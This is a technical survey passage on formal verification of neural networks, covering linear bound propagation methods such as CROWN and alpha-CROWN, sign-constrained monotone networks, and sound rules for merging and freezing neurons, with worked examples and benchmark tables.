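| 0.25 | 0.5 + 0.5v | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 − 0.5v | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2 − v | 2 |

All five bounds are valid, but those with α = 0 and α = 1 are no better than the upper bound from IBP.

### A coefficient's sign and a neuron's sign

The method also works for neurons without signs. Once we replace the later layers with a linear function, that function is increasing or decreasing in each neuron, even if the original output is not, and the sign of the neuron's coefficient shows which.

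If the weight rule gives a neuron a sign, the neuron's coefficient in the output bound has the same sign or is zero. Each coefficient is a sum over paths to the output, and each path contributes the product of its weights and the slopes of the lines along it. The slopes are never negative, so if the product of the weights is positive on every path from a neuron, its coefficient cannot be negative. Computing an upper bound on the output then never requires the neuron's lower line.

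A neuron with opposing paths can have a coefficient of either sign. In the running example, suppose v = ReLU(x), with x between −2 and 2. With α = 0.25, the coefficient of v in the upper bound is 0.5, so the next step uses the upper line of v. With α = 0.75, the coefficient is −0.5, so the next step uses the lower line. Both choices are sound, although v has no sign.

The last step treats the inputs in the same way. *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2023) separates the positive and negative coefficients of CROWN's final lines and evaluates each group at the appropriate ends of the input intervals. The lines remain valid on every smaller box inside the original one, so the algorithm can cut the box and evaluate the same lines at new corners without analysing the network again.

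### When lines are worse than intervals

Interval bounds can be tighter than linear ones. For example, if y = −ReLU(z) with z between −1 and 1, IBP gives the exact range, −1 to 0. The linear method with α = 1 gives y ≤ −z, so its upper bound on y is 1. This bound is looser because the lower line for the ReLU goes down to −1, while IBP's lower bound is 0.

Fingerhut and colleagues compared the methods on networks built as the difference of two increasing subnetworks. They divided the width of each computed output interval by the width of the range found by sampling, so the ideal ratio is 1.

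| Method | Relative width, 4 layers | Relative width, 8 layers | Time, 8 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 1.166 | 1.053 | 2.35 ms |
| CROWN | 1.126 | 1.264 | 53.8 ms |
| α-CROWN | 1.002 | 1.002 | 4,330 ms |

With eight layers, IBP was faster than CROWN and gave tighter bounds. However, this architecture favours IBP because each subnetwork has only nonnegative weights and opposing effects combine only in the final subtraction. The result does not carry over to ordinary networks.

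IBP is generally faster than CROWN because it goes through the network only once. CROWN does a separate backward calculation for every neuron whose bounds it tightens, so it takes longer by a factor that grows with the number of neurons.

### Optimising the slopes

Every α from 0 to 1 gives a sound bound, so a tool can search for the best value without risking a wrong proof. α-CROWN, which Xu and colleagues introduced, starts with values from a quick heuristic and adjusts them by gradient descent to lower the upper bound on the output or raise the lower bound. In the running example, the upper bound near α = 0 is 2 − 2α, so a gradient step from α = 0 increases α towards 0.5.

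*Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) describes DeepPoly as the special case that sets each α to 0 or 1 by a heuristic and takes no gradient steps. In the running example, neither choice improves on IBP's upper bound. The best line for one neuron may not be best for the whole network. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022) observed this for sigmoid-shaped functions in *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks*, and proved that the best line for each neuron is also best for the network when the network has no negative weights.

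Before α-CROWN, many complete verifiers computed their bounds by linear programming. If the ranges of all the ReLU inputs are fixed, the best slopes α give the same bound as the standard linear program. But α-CROWN can get a tighter bound because the slopes in early layers also affect the ranges of later neurons, and narrower ranges give tighter lines. The linear program can't make this improvement while it keeps the ranges fixed. Gradient descent may not find the best slopes, but if it stops early the bound is still valid, though looser.

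### From bounds to complete verification

If the bounds don't prove the property, a verifier can use branch and bound. It chooses an undecided ReLU neuron, splits the problem into a case where the neuron is active and a case where it is inactive, and bounds each one. The neuron is linear in both cases, so its lines add no error. The verifier repeats this until it has proved every case, found a counterexample or run out of time.

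Xu and colleagues show that linear bounds alone do not make this procedure complete. A split might set one neuron as inactive and another as active when no input allows both. The backward calculation uses these states without checking that such an input exists, so it may fail to rule out an impossible case even after the verifier has split every neuron. Their verifier restores completeness by calling a linear programming solver when the number of unsolved cases grows too large.

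The tests used CIFAR-10 networks with a limit of one hour per query. On the deepest network, the new verifier took 82 seconds on average and timed out on 1.6% of queries, while the best competitor based on linear programming took 1,846 seconds and timed out on 18.4%. The new verifier was faster because it spent less time on each case. On a group of hard queries for another network, it examined about 97,000 cases on average, compared with 968 for its competitor, but finished in half the time. Each case took about 7 milliseconds instead of 1.3 seconds, partly because a graphics processor (GPU) can bound many cases at once.

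The follow-up method in *Beta-CROWN* (2021) includes the assumptions about split neurons in the bounds. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that the method gives these assumptions adjustable multipliers, called β, and optimises them together with α. It therefore does not need to solve a linear program for each case. When a query has few inputs, as in many control problems, a verifier can also split the input box into smaller ones. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) reports that the combined tool, α,β-CROWN, can process tens of thousands of these smaller boxes at once on a GPU.

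Ladner and colleagues report that the best tools in both the 2025 and 2026 editions of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) used these methods, combining linear bounds on GPUs with branch and bound. Eight teams entered in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). In 2026, α,β-CROWN came first in both parts of the competition. In the main part it scored 2,344 points, ahead of Vibecheck with 2,278.6 and PyRAT with 1,813.6.

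α,β-CROWN proved 1,982 properties in the main part and found 1,182 counterexamples, with one answer counted as incorrect. SuperSimple, which computes bounds without branch and bound, found 1,007 counterexamples but proved only 544 properties. The tools differ in other ways and did not enter all the same benchmarks, so this is only a rough indication of how much branch and bound contributes. It does suggest that the main advantage of the more elaborate tool lies in proving properties, where the quality of the bounds matters most.

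## Networks trained under sign constraints

Ordinary training leaves weights of both signs in every layer, so a verifier has to split neurons or bound derivatives before it can use the sign of each neuron's effect on the output. A developer can avoid this work by restricting the weights during training so that this sign is known from the start for every hidden neuron.

### Non-negative weights

Suppose every activation function is nondecreasing and only the weights from the inputs to the first hidden layer can be negative. Then every path from a hidden neuron to the output is positive, so the weight rule labels every hidden neuron as increasing.

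An input is increasing if none of the weights out of it is negative, and decreasing if none is positive. If every input is increasing or decreasing, the corner rule gives the exact range of the output on any box from two evaluations of the network. Runje and Shankaranarayana (2022), in *Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, let the developer mark each input as increasing, decreasing or free. Their first layer replaces a weight w by |w| for an increasing input and by −|w| for a decreasing one, and leaves it unchanged for a free one. All later layers use |w|.

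*Learning Monotone Dynamics by Neural Networks* (2020) enforces the constraint differently, by resetting negative weights to zero or to small random numbers after each training step. Fingerhut and colleagues tried setting negative weights to zero every 30 passes through the data. After 120 passes, 32.3% of the weights were exactly zero, and R² (the share of the variation in the target that the network reproduces) had fallen from 0.98 to 0.76. They use absolute values instead. Their training is sensitive to the initial weights because non-negative weights cannot cancel each other in a sum. When they made the initial weights about three and a half times larger, the network failed to learn its target.

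### What such networks cannot represent

A network that is monotone in each input cannot represent a function that rises and then falls in one input. With ReLU, non-negative weights also rule out many increasing functions, because the output is always convex. This means that between any two points on its graph, the graph never lies above the straight line joining them. A weighted sum of convex functions with non-negative weights is convex, and so is the ReLU of a convex function, so convexity passes from each layer to the next.

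For example, h(x) = min(x, 1) rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 1, then stays at 1. Let g be a convex function that differs from h by at most e on [0, 2]. Convexity requires g(1) ≤ (g(0) + g(2))/2. The left side is at least 1 − e and the right side is at most ½ + e, so e is at least ¼. Adding neurons cannot reduce this error. Runje and Shankaranarayana show the same effect with x³ on [−1, 1], where increasing the number of neurons from 2 to 32 did not significantly improve the approximation.

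Their remedy is to use three activation functions in each layer:

- ReLU(x), which is convex
- −ReLU(−x), which equals min(x, 0) and is concave
- a bounded function, which for ReLU clips x to the range from −1 to 1.

All three functions are nondecreasing, so the neurons keep their signs. One neuron with the second function is enough for the example above, since min(x, 1) = 1 + min(x − 1, 0). Runje and Shankaranarayana prove that networks with all three functions can approximate any continuous monotone function on a closed and bounded set.

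*Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025) proves that plain ReLU also suffices if all the weights are non-positive and the network has four layers of weights. The negative signs cancel in pairs, so the output is still increasing in every input. The output is decreasing in every neuron of the first and third hidden layers and increasing in every neuron of the second.

Monotone networks can approximate every monotone function, but according to *Size and depth of monotone neural networks* (2022), they can need many more neurons than unconstrained networks to approximate the same function.

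### Early uses in credit and medicine

Runje and Shankaranarayana trace sign-constrained weights to work by Archer and Wang in 1993. This early research used monotonicity to build prior knowledge into a model. Sill and Abu-Mostafa (1996), in *Monotonicity Hints*, added a penalty for monotonicity violations to the training objective. The penalty discouraged violations without ruling them out, and it improved predictions on credit card applications and a medical diagnosis problem.

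*Monotonic Networks* (Sill, 1997) introduced an architecture whose output is guaranteed to be monotonic. Its first layer computes several groups of weighted sums, with weights of fixed sign. The network then takes the maximum within each group and the minimum over the groups. Both operations preserve monotonicity. The maximum produces the convex parts of the function, and the minimum produces the concave parts.

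Sill tested the network on 196 corporate bonds, predicting each bond's credit rating from ten financial ratios. The best monotonic network had an average test error of 3.43 over 200 splits into training and test data, compared with 4.09 for a linear model and 3.77 for the best standard network. Standard networks without early stopping fitted the training data more closely but did worse than the linear model on new bonds, so the constraint helped by preventing overfitting.

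Daniels and Velikova extended the architecture in 2010 to functions that are monotone in only some inputs. They also proved that sigmoid networks with non-negative weights can approximate any continuous nondecreasing function of k variables with at most k hidden layers. Runje and Shankaranarayana report that both kinds of network are difficult to train, and give fairness and trust as further reasons to want monotonicity.

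### Why the closest lines can prove less

Sign constraints also make it easier to choose lines for a linear relaxation. A sigmoid neuron computes σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and a verifier can enclose this curve between many pairs of lines. A common rule is to choose the lines that leave the least area between line and curve. Zhang and colleagues show with a small network that lines chosen this way can give worse results than lines further from the curve.

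The network has two inputs between −1 and 1 and two sigmoid neurons, which receive the sums x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. The property is that the first output score always exceeds the second. The ranges that they report match the margin

y = 7σ(x₁ + x₂) − σ(x₁ − x₂).

| Lines | Computed range of y |
|---|---|
| Least area | −0.079 to 6.073 |
| Tangents at the two ends of the interval | 0.177 to 5.817 |
| Best lines for this network | 0.307 to 5.693 |

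The true range is about 0.334 to 5.666, so the property holds, but the least-area lines don't prove it. The margin is smallest at x₁ = x₂ = −1, where the first neuron's input is −2 and the second's is 0. At −2 the first neuron's value is 0.119, but the least-area lower line gives 0.064, and this error is multiplied by 7. The tangent is exact there. For the second neuron, the tangent used as the upper line is less accurate at 0 than the least-area line (0.67 instead of 0.527), but this error is counted only once. The lower bound of 0.177 comes from rounded coefficients; exact tangents give 0.164, which still proves the property. The best choice is a tangent for the first neuron and a least-area line for the second.

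The best lines therefore depend on the rest of the network. When Zhang and colleagues compared existing tools on 20 sigmoid networks with weights of both signs, VeriNet certified the largest disturbances on 13 and DeepCert on the other seven.

### When the best line for each neuron is best for the network

Zhang and colleagues define the tightest lines for a neuron as those that do not widen its output range. If the neuron's input lies between l and u, the lower line must equal σ(l) at l and the upper line must equal σ(u) at u. Among these lines, they choose the ones that enclose the least area.

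Their theorem states that these lines also give the tightest possible bounds on each output of the network under two conditions:

- All the weights from any one input to the first hidden layer have the same sign.
- No later weight is negative.

Under these conditions, each input affects all the neurons in the same direction, so every neuron takes its lowest value at the same corner of the input box. The lower lines are exact at that corner. Because later weights are non-negative, the lower bound is computed from lower lines only and equals the true minimum of the output, so no other choice of lines can improve it. By the same argument at the opposite corner, the upper bound equals the true maximum.

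The theorem has limited practical use, because the corner rule gives the same exact range for each score with two evaluations and no lines. Lines could still help with the margin between two scores, since they preserve each score's dependence on the shared inputs. But the theorem doesn't cover the margin, because subtracting one score from the other introduces negative weights.

To test the theorem, Zhang and colleagues trained 89 networks with non-negative weights on three sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs). They took the first 100 test images from each set, discarded those that the network misclassified, and searched for the largest disturbance of each image that they could prove harmless. They also reimplemented the line-choosing rules of VeriNet, DeepCert and RobustVerifier. On every network, their own rule certified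 larger disturbances on average than the other three. The table gives the gain over the best of those three on each network.

| Activation function | Networks | Smallest gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 27 | 2.5% | 61% |
| Tanh | 30 | 0.9% | 146% |
| Arctan | 32 | 0.6% | 66% |

The paper's abstract reports an improvement of up to 251.28%, but this figure compares the standard deviations of the certified disturbances across images. The largest improvement in average certified disturbance is 207.77%, over RobustVerifier. The comparison also omits interval bound propagation (IBP), which is exact for each score on these networks.

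The constraint limited the networks' accuracy, which was about 90% on MNIST, 85% on Fashion MNIST and only 40% on CIFAR-10. Even the least accurate CIFAR-10 network in Mao and colleagues' comparison of training methods classified 42.2% of images correctly.

The theorem doesn't apply to networks with weights of both signs. Among 20 such networks, the new rule certified larger disturbances than all three others on the 11 convolutional ones. On the nine fully connected ones, it certified disturbances 5% to 12% smaller than VeriNet and DeepCert did.

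### Subtracting one increasing network from another

Most functions that people want a network to learn rise in some places and fall in others. Fingerhut and colleagues make room for them by training two subnetworks, Φ₊ and Φ₋, both with non-negative weights, and subtracting the second from the first:

Φ(x) = Φ₊(x) − Φ₋(x).

The hidden neurons of Φ₊ are increasing for the output Φ and those of Φ₋ are decreasing. The network resembles one that a tool has already split, except that the two halves share no edges before the final subtraction. If the inputs range over the box from a to b, the output lies between

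Φ₊(a) − Φ₋(b) and Φ₊(b) − Φ₋(a).

Computing both bounds takes one forward pass at a and one at b. These are the bounds given by the decomposition function d(x, y) = Φ₊(x) − Φ₋(y). Interval bound propagation (IBP) gives the same bounds on this architecture, because there are no negative weights before the subtraction.

The width of the enclosure is the increase in Φ₊ from a to b plus the increase in Φ₋, so it depends on how the network splits a function between Φ₊ and Φ₋. The function in the running example can be split in at least two ways for v between 0 and 2.

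| Φ₊(v) | Φ₋(v) | Rise of Φ₊ | Rise of Φ₋ | Bounds on y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | 2·ReLU(v − 1) | 2 | 2 | −2 to 2 |
| min(v, 1) | ReLU(v − 1) | 1 | 1 | −1 to 1 |

Both rows describe the same function, but the second separates the function's rises from its falls, so Φ₋ cancels none of the rise of Φ₊. ReLU alone cannot produce the second division because min(v, 1) is not convex. Fingerhut and colleagues divide each hidden layer equally between ReLU(x), −ReLU(−x) and tanh.

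To make training favour the narrower enclosure, they add its width to the loss. For an input x with target t, the loss is

(Φ(x) − t)² + β · (width of the enclosure on a box around x),

where β sets the weight of the penalty. (With several outputs, both terms are sums over the outputs.) An evaluation needs three forward passes, one for the prediction and two for the enclosure. Certified training with IBP, by contrast, penalises wide bounds only through the worst possible loss.

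### A lower limit on the width

Fingerhut and colleagues also prove that, however Φ is divided into two nondecreasing functions, the width of the enclosure is at least the total variation ν. To define ν, they take a sequence of points in the box, a ≤ x⁰ ≤ x¹ ≤ … ≤ xᵖ ≤ b, in which no input decreases, and add up the absolute changes in Φ from each point to the next. The total variation is the least upper bound of these sums over all such sequences.

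At each step of the sequence, neither Φ₊ nor Φ₋ can fall, so their difference Φ changes by at most the sum of their rises. Over all steps, these changes add up to at most the total rise of Φ₊ plus the total rise of Φ₋, which is the width of the enclosure.

Some division always attains this limit. Let ν(x) be the total variation of Φ on the box from a to x, and set

Φ₊(x) = (ν(x) + Φ(x))/2 and Φ₋(x) = (ν(x) − Φ(x))/2.

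Their difference is Φ. Both are nondecreasing because, as x increases, ν(x) grows by at least as much as Φ rises or falls. Their sum is ν(x), which rises from 0 at a to ν at b, so the width is exactly ν. In the running example, ν(v) = v, and the formulas give min(v, 1) and ReLU(v − 1), the second division in the table. Therefore, no division into a difference can give a narrower range than −1 to 1.

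The limit can still be much larger than the width of the true range. A function that goes from 0 to 1 and back five times has a range of width 1 but a total variation of 10. The limit equals the range's width if the function is increasing in every input or decreasing in every input. If the function increases in some inputs and decreases in others, the two may or may not be equal. On the unit square, x₁ − x₂ and x₁(1 − x₂) both have a total variation of 2, but their ranges have widths 2 and 1 respectively. The architecture therefore suits functions with few reversals within each box. Fingerhut and colleagues point out that more general decomposition functions, which need not be differences, can give tighter bounds.

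### Accuracy, tightness and speed

The main test function was sin x + 0.3 sin 3x + 0.05x for x between −3 and 3. In two other tests, the network predicted how the states of a pendulum and a pair of connected water tanks change. Each subnetwork had only 32 neurons per hidden layer.

The constrained networks' R² was at most 0.011 lower than that of unconstrained networks, and the authors conclude that the architecture maintains accuracy. When R² is close to 1, however, a small difference can mean a much larger error. With four layers on the main test function, R² was 0.9895 for the constrained network and 0.9998 for the unconstrained one, so the constrained network left about 50 times as much of the variation unexplained. With two layers, the constrained network was slightly more accurate.

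The comparison of bounds applies every method to networks trained on the same function without the width penalty. One method uses zonotopes, symmetric flat-sided shapes that record how neurons vary together. The table gives the width of each computed interval divided by the width of the range found by sampling.

| Layers | Two forward passes | Zonotopes | CROWN | α-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.58 | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.001 |
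| 3 | 2.00 | 1.14 | 1.12 | 1.004 |
| 6 | 1.07 | 1.25 | 1.18 | 1.002 |
| 8 | 1.05 | 1.44 | 1.26 | 1.002 |

The two forward passes give the same bounds as IBP. On shallow networks, these bounds were much looser than those of the other methods, but on deep networks they were tighter than those of zonotopes and CROWN. α-CROWN gave the tightest bounds at every depth. With eight layers, the two passes were 32 times faster than zonotopes, 256 times faster than CROWN and 20,600 times faster than α-CROWN. They were about 11 times faster than IBP, but the share of that difference due to the software was not measured.

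In a separate test with three-layer networks, the penalty removed most of the looseness.

| β | Relative width, test function | R², test function | Relative width, tanks | R², tanks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.821 | 0.985 | 1.883 | 1.000 |
| 0.01 | 1.024 | 0.986 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.05 | 1.004 | 0.988 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| 0.2 | 1.000 | 0.980 | 1.000 | 0.985 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.939 | 1.000 | 0.865 |

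A small penalty tightened the bounds and barely reduced accuracy. Once the enclosure matches the true range, a larger β can narrow it only by making the function itself vary less, so accuracy falls in the last rows.

With 100 inputs, the relative width was 1.167 for the new architecture and 360 for zonotopes applied to an unconstrained network. This comparison is harder to interpret than the one with 20 inputs because at least one of the unconstrained networks had an R² below 0.9, and the paper's appendix excludes such cases from comparisons. With 20 inputs, where this problem does not arise, the relative widths were 1.073 and 1.77.

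In another experiment, the bounds on the tanks' next state were fed back into the network for up to 40 steps. With eight layers, the sign-constrained network's enclosure stayed close to the sampled states, while the median zonotope enclosure of an unconstrained network exceeded a size of one million after 11 steps. The tank system is a favourable test for the new architecture because, for a constant inflow, higher current water levels never lead to lower levels at the next step.

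### An earlier use in verification

Fingerhut and colleagues state that, to their knowledge, nobody had used enforced monotonicity for formal verification. They do not cite Zhang and colleagues, who had trained networks with non-negative weights in 2022 and proved that the constraint makes their linear bounds optimal. Mao and colleagues had also shown in 2023 that IBP is exact for linear networks without negative weights.

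The 2026 paper goes beyond this earlier work. Its networks can represent functions that both rise and fall, its training narrows the bounds directly, and the total variation shows how much narrower they could become. But its evidence so far comes from small regression problems, while Zhang and colleagues tested image classifiers with non-negative weights and up to 12,300 neurons.

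## Merging and freezing neurons of known sign

If every hidden neuron is increasing or decreasing, a tool can replace the network with an over-approximation, a smaller network whose output is never lower than the original's. Merging combines several neurons of one layer into one, and freezing replaces a neuron with a constant. Both change neuron values only in the direction that cannot lower the output.

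### The merge rule

To merge two increasing neurons j and k in the same hidden layer, a tool removes both and adds a new neuron t:

- The weight into t from each neuron of the previous layer is the larger of that neuron's weights into j and k.
- The bias of t is the larger of the two biases.
- The weight from t to each neuron of the next layer is the sum of the weights from j and k to that neuron.

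For two decreasing neurons, the tool takes the smaller incoming weights and the smaller bias. The outgoing weights still add up.

Elboher and colleagues stated the rule for networks whose biases are all zero, and Liu and colleagues added the line about biases. That line follows from the one about incoming weights, because a bias acts like a weight from an extra neuron whose value is always 1.

### Why the output cannot fall

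Suppose that j and k are increasing and that no neuron in the previous layer has a negative value. Let uₚ be the value of neuron p in that layer, and let wⱼₚ and wₖₚ be its weights into j and k.

1. Since uₚ is not negative, max(wⱼₚ, wₖₚ)·uₚ is at least wⱼₚ·uₚ and at least wₖₚ·uₚ. Adding these terms over the previous layer, and then the larger bias, gives t a weighted sum at least as large as those of j and k.
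2. ReLU never decreases, so the value vₜ is at least vⱼ and at least vₖ.
3. Let c and d be the weights from j and k to some neuron in the next layer. That neuron now receives (c + d)·vₜ = c·vₜ + d·vₜ, which is what it would receive in the original network if j and k both had the value vₜ.
4. Merging therefore has the same effect on the output as raising j and k to vₜ. Both are increasing, so by the lemma on moving a whole layer the output cannot fall.

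For decreasing neurons, the minimum makes vₜ at most vⱼ and at most vₖ, and lowering decreasing neurons cannot lower the output either.

This proof does not depend on the signs of c and d, so the two neurons must share an inc/dec label but can have different pos/neg labels. For example, if j has an outgoing weight of 2 to an increasing neuron and k has an outgoing weight of −3 to a decreasing one, then both j and k are increasing, although j is pos and k is neg. The merged neuron has both edges, so raising its value raises the increasing neuron and lowers the decreasing one.

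A tool can merge again without relabelling the network if its labels came from the weight rule. The new neuron t is increasing, because raising it amounts to raising j and k together. Labels in earlier layers also remain valid, because if a neuron's weights into j and k have the same sign, the larger weight has that sign too.

Signs that come from bounds on derivatives may change when other neurons are merged. For example, when p is between 0 and 4, ReLU(p) + ReLU(10 − 2p) equals 10 − p, which decreases in p. Merging the two ReLU neurons gives 2·ReLU(p + 10), which increases in p. A tool that relies on such signs must therefore recompute them before it merges p with another neuron.

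### Three neurons into one

Elboher and colleagues illustrate the rule with three increasing neurons v₁, v₂ and v₃ and the output

y = 5·ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂) + 3·ReLU(4x₁ − x₂) + 4·ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂).

Merging v₁ and v₂ gives a neuron with the larger of their weights from x₁, which is 4, and the larger of their weights from x₂, which is −1. Its outgoing weight is the sum of theirs, which is 8. Merging this neuron with v₃ leaves one neuron with outgoing weight 12. The table also shows the result of merging v₁ and v₃ first.

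| Merged neurons | Output formula | y at (1, 0) | y at (1, 1) | y at (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | the original | 25 | 9 | 50 |
| v₁ and v₂ | 8·ReLU(4x₁ − x₂) + 4·ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂) | 40 | 24 | 100 |
| v₁ and v₃ | 9·ReLU(2x₁ − 2x₂) + 3·ReLU(4x₁ − x₂) | 30 | 9 | 69 |
| all three | 12·ReLU(4x₁ − x₂) | 48 | 36 | 132 |

Within one group, the order of the merges doesn't affect the final result, because the merged neuron always has the largest incoming weights in the group and the sum of the outgoing ones. But the order matters if the tool stops early. Elboher and colleagues find the largest difference between the incoming weights of each pair, and merge the pair with the smallest such difference. The differences are 3 for v₁ and v₂, 2 for v₂ and v₃, and 1 for v₁ and v₃, so they would merge v₁ and v₃ first.

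The increase in output can change the answer to a query. In their 2022 paper on residual reasoning, Elboher and colleagues merge two pairs of neurons in another small network, which raises the output at the input (3, 1) from −6 to 6. If the property is that the output never exceeds 0, this input becomes a spurious counterexample.

Merging is exact when the neurons have identical incoming weights and biases. With ReLU, a tool can sometimes make them identical by rescaling, because ReLU(s·z) = s·ReLU(z) for any positive s. In the example from Cohen and colleagues, v₁ = 10x and v₂ = x have outgoing weights of 3 and 4, so the output for positive x is 34x, but merging them gives 70x. If the tool first divides the incoming weight of v₁ by 10 and multiplies its outgoing weight by 10, both neurons compute ReLU(x), and merging them gives 34x.

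### Why the signs must match

Let h₁ = ReLU(2x), h₂ = ReLU(x) and y = h₁ − h₂, so y increases with h₁ and decreases with h₂. At x = 1, the true output is 2 − 1 = 1. Merging the two neurons gives an outgoing weight of 1 − 1 = 0, so the new output is 0 whether the tool takes the larger incoming weight or the smaller one. The merged network is not an over-approximation, because its output is below the true output.

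The merged value is safe only if it is at least h₁, because h₁ is increasing, and at most h₂, because h₂ is decreasing. No such value exists when h₁ is greater than h₂. If h₁ never exceeded h₂, any value between them would be safe, but the labels alone do not guarantee this.

The two copies of a split neuron have equal values, so merging them before any other change undoes the split without error. But the restored neuron has no sign, so the tool can't merge it with others.

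### Negative values in the previous layer

Step 1 of the proof fails if a value in the previous layer can be negative, because the larger weight then gives the smaller product. Take two increasing neurons with weights of 1 and 4 from a single input x, biases of 2 and outgoing weights of 1:

y = ReLU(x + 2) + ReLU(4x + 2).

At x = −1, the neurons have the values 1 and 0, so y = 1. The merged network computes 2·ReLU(4x + 2), which is 0 at x = −1.

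This can lead to a false proof. For x between −1 and −0.5, the merged network outputs 0, while the original outputs between 1 and 1.5. A verifier that received only the merged network would report that the output never exceeds 0. The tool checks each counterexample on the original network before accepting it, so it does not accept false ones.

In a ReLU network, the condition can fail only in the first hidden layer, since later hidden layers receive the outputs of ReLU neurons, which are never negative. Pixel brightness on a scale from 0 to 1 meets the condition, but an angle measured left and right of an aircraft's heading does not, and neither does an input shifted to have an average of zero.

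The papers on merging do not apply the non-negativity condition consistently. In the caption to their three-neuron example, Elboher and colleagues justify a merge by noting that x₁ and x₂ are non-negative because they are outputs of ReLU neurons. Their general lemma covers every input x without this restriction, and they omit its proof for lack of space. Their 2022 paper refers to the earlier one for the proof. Liu and colleagues also state their lemma for every input, arguing informally that taking the maximum makes the merged neuron at least as large as the originals.

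The three-neuron example shows why the lemma needs the condition. If x₁ and x₂ could be negative, the original output at (−1, −1) would be 5·1 + 0 + 4·1 = 9. Merging v₁ and v₂ would lower it to 4, and merging all three neurons would lower it to 0.

### A bias that restores the guarantee

If every input has a known lower bound, a small correction makes the merge sound. Let lₚ be the lower bound of input xₚ, and define the shifted input x′ₚ = xₚ − lₚ, which is never negative. Since xₚ = x′ₚ + lₚ, neuron j computes the same weighted sum as before if it receives the shifted inputs and its bias becomes

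bⱼ + Σₚ wⱼₚ·lₚ.

The rewritten network is equivalent to the original and meets the condition, so the ordinary merge rule applies. In the example with x ≥ −1, the biases become 2 − 1 = 1 and 2 − 4 = −2. The merged neuron has a weight of 4 and a bias of 1, so the output is 2·ReLU(4x′ + 1). At x = −1, x′ is 0 and the output is 2, which is above the original output of 1.

A tool can get the same result without shifting the inputs. If w̄ₚ is the largest weight from input p into any of the merged neurons, the merged neuron needs the bias

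b̄ = maxⱼ ( bⱼ − Σₚ (w̄ₚ − wⱼₚ)·lₚ ),

where j runs over the merged neurons. For the example, this is the larger of 2 + 3 = 5 and 2, so the merged output is 2·ReLU(4x + 5). It is the smallest bias that keeps the merged sum at or above every original sum, because the gap between w̄ₚxₚ and wⱼₚxₚ is smallest at xₚ = lₚ. When all lower bounds are zero, the formula reduces to the ordinary rule. For decreasing neurons, the smallest weights replace the largest ones and the minimum over j replaces the maximum.

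The correction reduces precision, but a different weight can recover some of it if the inputs also have upper bounds. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1 and the merged neuron has the average weight, 2.5. The smallest safe bias is then 3.5, because 2.5x + 3.5 equals the larger of the two original sums at both ends of the interval and lies above it in between.

| Network | x = −1 | x = 0 | x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
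| Original | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Merged, uncorrected: 2·ReLU(4x + 2) | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| Merged, corrected bias: 2·ReLU(4x + 5) | 2 | 10 | 18 |
| Merged, average weight: 2·ReLU(2.5x + 3.5) | 2 | 7 | 12 |

The formula for b̄ can also make a merge tighter when a lower bound is above zero. Suppose x is at least 1 and the two sums are x + 5 and 4x. The ordinary rule gives 4x + 5, while the formula gives 4x + 2, which equals the larger sum at x = 1. In later layers, the lower bound must hold in the network as it stands just before the merge. A bound computed for the original network may fail, because merging decreasing neurons in an earlier layer can lower the values in later layers.

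### The same check for sigmoid and tanh

The proof requires a nondecreasing activation function and non-negative values in the previous layer. Sigmoid is nondecreasing and its values lie between 0 and 1, so only the first hidden layer needs the correction. Tanh is also nondecreasing, but its values lie between −1 and 1, so the second requirement can fail in every layer.

Suppose the two neurons with weights 1 and 4 and biases of 2 use tanh, and the neuron that feeds them has a value close to −1. At −1, the original output is tanh(1) + tanh(−2), or about −0.20. Merging without a correction gives 2·tanh(−2), or about −1.93, which is too low. With lₚ = −1, the formula gives a bias of 5, and the merged output is 2·tanh(1), or about 1.52.

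The method of Liu and colleagues therefore extends to tanh networks only if merging includes a corrected bias.

The correction can also make merging much less useful. Suppose the previous layer has 50 tanh neurons, and the merged neuron's incoming weights exceed those of one of the original neurons by 0.1 on average. When the previous layer's values are near zero, the merged sum is at least 5 above that neuron's sum. If the original sum was also near zero, the merged neuron's value is above 0.999, close to tanh's upper limit of 1. Narrower ranges for the previous layer's values would reduce this error.

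### Freezing a neuron

Merging can be very imprecise when the incoming weights differ a lot, so Liu and colleagues add a second way to remove neurons, called freezing. It sets a neuron's incoming weights to zero and replaces its value with a constant, which is the value's upper bound if the neuron is increasing and its lower bound if the neuron is decreasing.

Freezing is sound because, for every permitted input, it can only raise the value of an increasing neuron and only lower the value of a decreasing one. By the definition of a sign, neither change can lower the output. The proof holds for any incoming weights, even if the previous layer has negative values, but it depends on the query because the neuron's bounds hold only for the permitted inputs.

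A frozen neuron remains in the network until the tool propagates its constant. If the constant is a and the frozen neuron has an edge of weight w to a neuron in the next layer, the tool adds w·a to that neuron's bias. After doing this for every outgoing edge, the tool deletes the frozen neuron without changing the network's output.

Liu and colleagues describe the frozen value as a new bias. This works with ReLU, which leaves a non-negative constant unchanged. With tanh, a bias of 0.9 would produce a value of only about 0.72, so the tool must add the constant directly to the next layer's biases.

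Their example has two increasing neurons and the output

y = 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 1) + ReLU(4x₁ − 3x₂ + 2).

The weights on x₂ are inferred from the three outputs they report. At the input (1, 1), the neurons have values 1 and 3, so the output is 5. Merging them gives 3·ReLU(4x₁ − x₂ + 2), which is 15. They then assume that v₁, the neuron with outgoing weight 2, ranges from 0 to 2, as it does when both inputs are between 0 and 1. Freezing v₁ at 2 and propagating the constant gives 4 + ReLU(4x₁ − 3x₂ + 2), which is 7.

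At other inputs in this box, merging can be the more precise of the two.

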